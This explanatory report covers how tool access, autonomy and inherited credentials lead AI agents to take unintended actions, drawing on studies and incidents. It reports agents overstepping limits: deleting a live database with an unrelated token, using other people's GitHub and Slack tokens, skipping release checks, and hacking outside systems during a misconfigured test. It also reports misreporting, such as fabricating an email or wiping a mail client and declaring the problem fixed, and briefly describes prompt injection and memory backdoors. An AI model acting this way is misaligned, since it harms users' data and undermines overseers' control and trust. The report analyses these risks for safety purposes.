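# How tool use, long-running autonomy and system access affect unintended actions by AI agents

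## What is an AI agent, and when is its action unintended?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools in a loop, seeing each result before its next step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, so a person has to act on whatever it suggests. An agent can run commands, edit files, open web pages and operate other programs, so it can change computer systems directly. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent as a controller that translates a person's intent into procedures, whether in a software repository, a browser, a company's systems or a robot.

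The mechanics of AI agents are clearest in coding agents, which write and repair software, because their makers have published how they work. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### One small task from start to finish

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, follows Claude Code through a job that a programmer can hand over in one line: fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (Tests, in this sense, are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.)

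The harness is the software around the model that supplies instructions, executes tool calls and enforces permissions. It first sends the model the programmer's line, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, edit a file, open a page or use another program. Here the model requests a test run. The harness runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests and receives the contents of auth.ts and its test file. Next it requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests, and all three pass. The model's last response is a sentence reporting the fix. It contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop.

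The whole run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one task from first instruction to stop, took five tool calls. The model only produced text, and the harness acted on the requests in that text. The programmer never said which files to read or what the repair should be. Each step depended on the result of the one before it, which makes an agent useful on a problem nobody has diagnosed yet but also means nobody can list its actions in advance.

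The run stopped because the model stopped requesting tools, even though nobody had checked the repair. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same stopping rule in OpenAI's agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls before its closing message. That message may be a question to the user. Developers can cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent. Anthropic warns that without a cap, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

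(A warning about vocabulary, since it affects any count of incidents. Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a turn, so the auth.ts job took four turns. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's closing reply, which makes the same job one turn. A rate of incidents "per turn" could differ fourfold between the two companies with no difference in behaviour.)

Xu describes the loop in general terms. At step t, the model receives an observation of its environment, along with whatever the system retrieves from memory, and proposes an action. A validation step checks the proposal. Executing the validated action changes the environment from Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁, and the next observation comes from Eₜ₊₁. An executed error therefore changes the environment in which the agent takes its next step, rather than only leaving a wrong sentence in the record.

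Validation can be a permission prompt, where the user decides whether a particular tool call may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness shows a prompt before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in Claude Code's manual mode. The auth.ts job would need three prompts, one for the edit and one for each of the two test runs, unless the programmer had already approved the test command. In auto mode, the starting mode in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. The run can continue after a refusal by either the user or the classifier. The model receives the rejection as a tool result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

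A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. It limits what a command can reach, whether or not anyone reviewed the command. A sandbox can leave some tools uncovered. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools the user has connected from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

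The harness also keeps a transcript of the run, including messages, tool calls, results and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Claude Code saves one on the user's machine. For the auth.ts job, the transcript matters more than the closing message, because an agent that had weakened the tests to make them pass could have ended with the same cheerful sentence. Only the record of the edit would show the difference.

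### Access and authorisation

An agent's access is what it is technically able to read, change or reach, while its authorisation is what the people responsible have allowed it to do, which may be much less. According to Anthropic, when a programmer starts Claude Code in a folder, the agent can use the files in that folder and run any terminal command the programmer could run. Even if the programmer only asks it to fix some tests, it has enough access to delete or publish the project.

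Nobody writes an authorisation out in full, so someone has to infer it from a short request, and they can do so in more than one way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post on the classifier behind that mode, sets a strict rule that the user must have authorised the action itself, not just a goal it relates to. Whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order, and a request to clean up branches (parallel versions of a project) does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

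An action passes a looser test if the user would have approved it had the agent asked. The two tests give different results in a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it. If the guess was right, the user would have approved, so the action passes the looser test. It still fails the strict one, because the user never named that job and the agent could have picked a colleague's.

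If the strict rule applied to every action, it would flag nearly every step of the auth.ts run, because the programmer named none of the commands. Anthropic avoids this by allowing file reads and edits inside the project folder without running the classifier. The strict rule still applies to actions that could do real damage, and these are hard to judge. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the classifier allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark or approval by the user as consent for the action.

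An approval in a transcript is also weak evidence that the person wanted what followed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which the researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Human review caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Approval remains weak evidence even with a generous allowance for the experiment's limitations. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

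### Four kinds of harmful action

An unintended action is one with real effects that the people responsible for the agent did not want. An unsanctioned action is one outside the agent's authorisation, whether or not it causes harm. An action can be both, but an agent can also cause unwanted damage while doing authorised work, or exceed its authorisation with results that everyone likes.

Harmful actions by agents come in four kinds. The agent may make a mistake while doing something it was authorised to do. It may take an unsanctioned step to finish the task. It may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection). Or it may do harm because the user asked for it (misuse). Whether autonomy and access make agents riskier for people who mean well depends mainly on how they affect mistakes and unsanctioned steps.

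A mistake differs from an unsanctioned step in the action the agent tried to perform. The effect doesn't separate the two, because no one authorises the effect of a mistake either. For example, an agent with permission to delete a test database might delete a shared one, believing it is the test database. The action it attempted was authorised, but its belief was wrong. Anthropic calls this an honest mistake about the "blast radius", meaning how far an action's effects reach.

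An agent can understand its goal and still take unsanctioned steps, as happened in two cases from Anthropic's log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without stopping to ask, began searching configuration files for other credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that give whoever holds them access to a system. In the other, a check failed before the release of some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager" and notes that it is tricky to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving that has gone past a boundary.

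Some cases are hard to classify as either a mistake or an overstep. The agent that guessed at a job's name may have been mistaken about which job the user meant, or may have overstepped by acting on a guess at all. Two careful people could classify the same transcript differently, so separate counts of mistakes and oversteps will depend partly on who reads the transcripts.

Anthropic's list of causes also includes a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, though the company wrote at the time of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not see this in practice. Classifying actions by whether they were authorised does not require a separate category for this case, because such an action would be unauthorised whatever motive or other cause produced it.

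Prompt injection complicates a count of unintended actions because its results can look exactly like an agent's own overreach. An agent that sends a file of secret settings to an outside address may be following a hostile instruction in a document it just read, or it may have decided that sharing the file would help with debugging. The document's text, which is in the tool results, would show which. Anthropic's classifier is deliberately given only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that hostile text in the tool results cannot influence it. This design is sensible for blocking actions, but a tally of what the classifier blocked would mix attacks with overreach, and separating them would require the full transcripts.

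### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a software developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a report on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement to delete the old copy first.

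That old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other locations on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions intact but followed them and erased the working project they led to. The deletions also reached the folder where Git, a system for tracking versions of code, keeps a project's history. The developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The script had finished before the agent reported that it had broken something.

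Very little of this is supported by anything except the developer's word. Windows junctions are documented to lead elsewhere on a disk, and the reported mechanism is plausible, but the request, the sequence of events and the losses all come from a single post, since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* kept the word "allegedly" in its headline. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* dropped it, although its only listed source was TechRadar. Several articles therefore rely on one person's account. Antipov states that there was no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss.

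The developer got the famous figure of 48,218 deleted live files by subtraction. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, and the developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and took the rest to be live files.

If the account is accurate, the deletion was a mistake within the agent's authorisation. The developer wanted a fresh mirror, clearing out the stale one is a normal way to get it, and nothing in the story suggests that the agent was aiming at the live project. The damage came from a false belief about where some folders led, and an agent that fully respected its authorisation but knew as little about junctions could have done the same thing. Nobody had asked for a new deletion script, so on Anthropic's strict rule the agent had arguably overstepped before it erased any files. That objection has some force, but the script was a means to the refresh that the developer had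 requested.

### Frequency, severity and scale

A single incident, even if fully confirmed, could show how bad a wrong action can get but not how often agents commit one. People discussing agent incidents often confuse how often agents act wrongly (frequency), how much damage each wrong act does (severity) and how many agents are running (scale). Total damage is roughly the number of runs times the unintended actions per run times the average damage per action.

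Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in an unwanted deletion. A company with 1,000 runs a day would average one deletion every ten days. If it expanded to 100,000 runs a day, it would average ten a day, and its staff might well conclude that the agents had become less reliable, even though the rate per run had not changed. If the rate per run halved while use grew tenfold, incidents would still rise fivefold, so the agents could seem less reliable even though they had improved.

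The severity of an unintended action depends heavily on things outside the agent. Xu ranks actions by reversibility and potential impact, from harmless read-only queries to deployments and payments. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic cautions that snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases. With a current backup, the same agent behaviour would have caused the September developer only an afternoon's inconvenience.

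Autonomy, which is how much an agent does between human decisions or checks, can affect each of the three. With fewer checks, more wrong actions may get through, which raises frequency. A wrong action may also run for longer before anyone notices. A Claude Code user can interrupt a running command with one key, but at more than 460 files a second, the rate in the developer's account, the key helps only someone who is already watching. Scale can also increase, because a person who no longer has to approve each step can run several agents at once.

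Wider access could make an agent's unsanctioned steps rarer but each mistake more damaging. An agent that can reach a company's live database can do more damage with one bad command than an agent confined to a scratch copy, even if both issue bad commands equally often. Access to more systems may also give an agent more ways to go wrong. But the agent in Anthropic's log looked for other credentials after an authentication error, and an agent that already had the right credential would not have had that error to work around.

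## What lets an agent change a real computer system?

An agent can change only what its tools can reach. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts tools by what they do and how general they are. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. A narrow tool might only send cryptocurrency, while a general one might control the mouse. General action tools add the most to what an agent can do, because nobody has to build a separate tool for each action.

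### The shell and the file system

The command shell is one of the most general tools an agent can have because it runs any program on the machine. An agent with a shell can install software, change settings, stop other programs or empty a disk. Accidents typically come from a command that is almost right. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, the agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which the shell treats as shorthand for the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead. When Anthropic tried out Claude Opus 4.6 internally before its release, the model concluded that a process it had started was broken and shut down every process the user had running.

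The shell has no general undo. A user can restart a stopped program, losing any unsaved work, but needs a copy to recover a deleted file. The shell also weakens rules that the harness places on other tools. A harness can stop its file-reading tool from opening a private folder, but that rule doesn't apply to a shell command that opens the same folder. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports.

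File access lets an agent read, write, move and delete documents and code. Zhong and colleagues studied the damage in 207 of their reports (158 confirmed incidents and 49 demonstrated attacks). Unwanted writes accounted for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. Overwriting gets less attention than a wiped drive but is easier to miss. Some agents, for example, replaced working source files with placeholder text. In 42% of the reports, the harm went beyond the project folder.

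Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover, 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to fix. These figures cover only reported incidents, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a bad edit they reversed in a minute. The figures therefore don't show how often file access goes wrong or what share of all file mistakes are permanent.

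### Screens, programming interfaces and networks

An agent with browser or screen control sees the screen and responds by clicking and typing. This lets it use any program with a window, including programs designed only for people. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on screen tasks that were impossible by design. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the agent sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. The user can delete an unwanted repository but may not be able to recall a sent email.

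An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program accepts from others. It lets an agent operate a service without using a screen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools to agents. A small program called an MCP server lists tools, such as those for managing a calendar, a database or a bank account, and any compatible harness can use them.

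Accidents with an API typically happen when an agent sends a valid request about the wrong object, such as a deletion command with another database's identifier in it. Whether anyone can undo the mistake depends on how the service was designed. Even a narrow tool can be dangerous. Stein points out that a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency can do immediate, irreversible damage.

Network access lets an agent fetch pages, download software and send data to other machines. The typical accident is leaking private data, which restoring a backup can't undo. People can change a leaked password, but they can't do the same with their medical history.

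### Credentials, memory, schedules and other agents

Stored credentials let an agent log in to systems that nobody connected it to. Developers' machines often hold tokens, strings of characters that programs use like passwords. In Anthropic's internal trial, someone asked Opus 4.6 to propose a code change on GitHub, a site for shared code, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched for a token and used one that it was aware belonged to somebody else, instead of asking the user to log in. In another case it used a token for the chat service Slack to post in a public channel from its user's account. An owner can cancel a token in minutes, but that doesn't undo the actions already taken with it, which may be recorded under the wrong person's name.

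Lasting memory consists of notes that the harness saves and supplies to later runs. With it, people don't have to explain a project afresh each time, but a false note, such as one that lists a database as disposable, can cause the same mistake in every later run. An attacker could also plant a note. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists writable memory as a way to install a lasting backdoor. Deleting a bad note is easy once someone suspects it, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

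A scheduled run starts at a set time, whether or not anyone is watching. An agent can also work unattended for long stretches without a schedule. *Cloud agents*, a guide from the cloud hosting company Railway, describes handing a task to an agent on a machine that is always available and reconnecting later. Suppose a nightly clean-up job uses a slightly wrong rule and deletes a few needed files each time. Running at night doesn't make the deletions harder to reverse, but if the company keeps backups for 30 days and someone notices the problem after 40, the earliest losses are permanent.

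Some agents can start other agents and divide a job among them. Claude Code gained an experimental feature for this, called Agent Teams, around the release of Opus 4.6, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.6*. One likely accident is that the user tells the first agent not to touch the live site, and the first agent leaves that out of its instructions to the others. Several agents can then make the same mistake at once. A person may have to find each agent to stop it, and undoing the damage means working out which agent did what.

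In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave agents many of these capabilities together, including lasting memory, email, chat, files and a shell. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes as attackers. The eleven resulting case studies include disclosures of sensitive information and destructive actions on the agents' systems. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports that in one case the agent wiped its own mail client and declared the problem fixed. The researchers were looking for failures and picked representative ones, so the study shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

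### Inherited rights and broad credentials

An agent usually has all the rights of the account it runs under, because operating systems grant rights to accounts. When a programmer starts a harness, the harness and every command it launches run under the programmer's account. If that account may delete a file, the operating system allows the deletion whether a person or a model chose it.

A sandbox can reduce these rights, but Zhong and colleagues found that most of the six major harnesses they examined either leave the sandbox off by default or offer to rerun a failed command outside it.

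Online services work in much the same way, except that they check a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the company's API accepted an agent's request because it carried a valid token, exactly as it would have accepted one from a person's command line or an automated script.

Companies also design products to let agents inherit the user's login because it is convenient. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that connects agents to the company's MCP server "using your existing CLI login", meaning the login the person already uses for typed commands. In the sample session on Railway's page for coding agents, the agent reports that it is "signed in as you".

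The alternative is to give each agent its own account with only the rights it needs. That takes work and, more fundamentally, an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows in advance exactly which rights the task will require. An agent with too few rights may fail halfway through the job, so people are tempted to grant more than it needs. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 4.6, it found that the model also occasionally used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed.

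An agent whose task is to change one web address may hold a credential that can also delete databases. The task doesn't require the power to delete, which matters only when something goes wrong. Security engineers therefore recommend "least privilege", which means giving each program only the rights it needs. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks through cloud services, where an intruder can move from one system to the next or run up large bills. An agent with such a token can affect the same systems by mistake.

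An agent that inherits its user's rights can't do anything that the user couldn't, but people hold many rights that they know not to use. An administrator may be able to delete the company's live database at any time, and the company relies on the administrator's judgement not to. Abdelwahab similarly argues that an experienced person knows the difference between "production" (the live system that customers use) and "staging" (a rehearsal copy) even when the API treats the two alike, but that an agent often doesn't.

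### Capabilities in combination

An agent needs both access to private files and a network connection to send those files to an outside server. With both, it could publish a company's customer list in two routine tool calls, one to read the file and one to upload it. Stein notes that some agent actions are harmful only in combination, and Dehghantanha argues that security risks come from the way a system's parts fit together as well as from manipulated prompts.

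Assessing an agent's tools one at a time therefore misses the dangers that come from combining them. The nine capabilities above make 36 possible pairs, and some accidents require three capabilities. For instance, an agent reading a file can find a credential and, if it has network access, use it to reach a service nobody meant to connect. A permission prompt usually shows a single tool call, so a person can approve every step of a harmful sequence without seeing their combined effect.

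Sometimes a single command contains the combination. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary build command, which turns source code into a working program. The project includes malicious code from an outside supplier, so the build also reads the user's login key and changes the shell's settings. Neither the agent nor the person approving the command can tell from its text that this will happen.

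When harm requires a combination of capabilities, removing any one of them prevents it. An agent that can read confidential files can't leak them over the network, however badly it behaves, if its machine is cut off from outside networks. This protection depends on the machine having no outside connection at all.

### Effective and granted access

An agent's effective access, meaning everything it can reach, is often wider than intended because of setup mistakes, stray credentials and software weaknesses.

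Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how far an agent's actual access can exceed the access it has been told it has. They happened during tests of AI models' hacking skills, in which each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 got harmful software onto 15 outside systems, and a credential from one of them gave it access to a security vendor's database.

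The misconfiguration only partly explains this. It connected the models to the internet but didn't give them permission to enter anyone's systems, and their hacking skill explains much of the rest. Access controls are software, so a rule that keeps an account out of a database works only if the program enforcing it has no flaw that the agent can find and use. A company that switches to a more skilled model may therefore widen its agent's access without changing any settings. Models are also still getting better at hacking. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

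These incidents are poor evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use, which seems reasonable for models whose users never ask for an attack. But effective access covers whatever an agent could do, even if it is unlikely to do it, so anyone relying on a software barrier still needs to know whether the agent could get through it if it tried.

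Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error in the incidents. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems from the test network and the company's name matched the fictional target's. The model treated access as a sign of authorisation, but a setup mistake or a stray credential can give an agent access it isn't authorised to use.

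### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. Railway, which hosted the database, replied in a post by Abdelwahab. Each side had an interest in blaming the other, so the points they agree on deserve the most confidence.

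The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, where a login detail didn't match what the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of cloud storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token for Railway's API to make the deletion, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses. Some later accounts misidentify the credential. For example, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an AWS key, which would be a credential for Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Abdelwahab, who were in a position to know, both describe a Railway token.

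Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that the screen showed no warning of this when PocketOS created the token. Abdelwahab replies that this token had access to the whole account but that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious.

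Both could be partly right. A token limited to staging should have protected the live database. But the project tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted by where they work, not by which operations they can perform. If PocketOS needed a token to manage web addresses for its live site, a project token might still have been able to delete the live storage.

The agent sent one request, which deleted the volume that held the live data. Crane says this took nine seconds. Railway's API didn't require confirmation. Abdelwahab confirms that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately.

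Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, although this one fits the other facts. On those facts, the deletion was unsanctioned, because the agent had no permission to delete any volume, and mistaken, because it apparently misjudged which data the volume held. The rule was only text in the agent's instructions, and nothing in the harness or in Railway's API enforced it.

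The backups appeared to be gone as well. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could recover, which was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect vehicles from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

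On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the API deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. So the deletion was reversible, but only by Railway, and PocketOS had no way of knowing that during the weekend before the recovery.

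Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it covered the recovery. Railway changed its API so that deletions now become final only after 48 hours. An agent that made the same request with the same token today would still be overstepping, but the customer would have two days to undo the deletion.

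## How much freedom do people give agents?

Access limits what an agent could do, but how much it does on its own also depends on its users, who can approve each step, watch and interrupt, or leave it to work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports detailed figures on this from late 2025 and early 2026. The data came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other companies run their own agents on Claude models.

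### How long agents work before stopping

The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, using "turn" in OpenAI's longer sense, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. At four turns a session, which Anthropic later found to be typical, a user would see one turn that long in about 250 sessions.

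The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced jumps, so users were probably also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the decline came from these new users and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower office tasks.

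Minutes are a crude measure of autonomy because they also depend on how fast the model runs. Opus 4.6 has a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on generating text, the same work would take 18 minutes in fast mode, with no more supervision than before.

Counting actions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A user's prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Prompts from people who knew more about the task led to more actions, about 12 for an expert and five for a novice.

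A classifier also sorted the decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. According to the developer, the September deletion of 48,000 files followed this pattern. The developer decided to refresh the mirror, and the agent decided how.

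The kind of work also changed over those months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. Tests can catch a bad repair before release, but a bad deployment may reach customers immediately.

Both sets of figures cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic says a substantial share of activity is non-interactive, meaning nobody needs to be at the keyboard. The figures therefore probably understate how long agents work alone.

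### A million tool calls

A Claude model read each tool call in the API sample, along with the preceding instructions and conversation, and judged how risky the action was and how closely people were supervising it. The model judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

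That last figure still amounts to about 8,000 calls. Most of them may have been what the customer wanted, since an irreversible action needn't be a mistake. The figure is also a share of calls, not of runs. Irreversible calls are surely spread unevenly across runs, because an agent that answers customers may send emails all day while one that edits code sends none. If they were spread evenly, more than half of all runs with 100 calls would contain at least one. Anthropic couldn't work out the actual share of runs because it had no reliable way to link API calls into complete runs. For the same reason, the study could miss harm that arises only from a combination of calls.

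The 73% is probably too high. When the researchers checked labels by hand, the model was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes counted a person who wasn't steering the agent, such as the author of a message the agent was moderating. On the other hand, a customer's staff might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

People were less involved in harder tasks. They appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

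The model also scored each action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which looks low for an action that can lose money immediately. The trades may have been simulated, but Anthropic could not tell, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. The scores are therefore better for comparing groups of actions than for deciding whether any one group is safe.

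The sample also overrepresents long jobs, because calls were chosen at random and long jobs make many calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and all the calls went to one provider's models. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents that gives some idea of practice elsewhere. In that survey, 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

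### From reading to acting

Stein's study measures which tools people give to agents across many providers, using MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrated projects, and entries that weren't working servers or didn't clearly define their tools left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

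A Claude model then classified each tool as a perception, reasoning or action tool. Fourteen human validators each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly download counts, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the increase came from general tools for operating a browser or a whole computer. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, compared with 51% for perception tools, so people download action tools out of proportion to their number.

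A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether an agent used it. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with one popular reading tool and nine rarely used action tools would make agents seem to use action tools much more than they do. Downloads also leave out most private tools and those built into a harness, such as Claude Code's shell. The study is good evidence that developers increasingly give agents tools that can change things, but it can't show what share of agents' steps make changes.

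The total grew far more than the share. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

### What agents could do if left alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

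Those 27 hours are human hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task. They then fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In its usual form, if p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

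The formula doesn't include how long the agent runs. A model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, because it types faster than any person, or spend ten hours failing at a task that a person could do in one. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 27 hours, and the agent fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours.

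The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The newest horizon would then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not be equally hard at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

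In its February study, Anthropic compared METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It concluded that people give models less latitude than they can handle, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". Anthropic acknowledged that the figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures difficulty and the other elapsed time. The gap is therefore poor evidence that people give agents too little latitude.

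Evidence from real work suggests that people may have good reason to limit agents' freedom. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use. The comparison implies that the time horizon, meaning the length of task that agents complete with 80% success, was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates for the same models based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution.

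The result depends heavily on the standard of success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That is close to METR's 50% standard, but the tasks are far shorter than 27 hours. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score, and real work often can't be scored that way. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

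An agent may be able to finish a day's programming alone when the goal is precise and a test can confirm the result, yet need frequent correction on a vague half-hour request, so a user who checks on it often isn't necessarily underusing it.

### What approval prompts achieve

An approval prompt appears before the agent acts, so a person who recognises a harmful action can block it. But people often don't recognise the harm. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands. The detection rate doesn't show whether they approved commands by habit or read them without understanding them.

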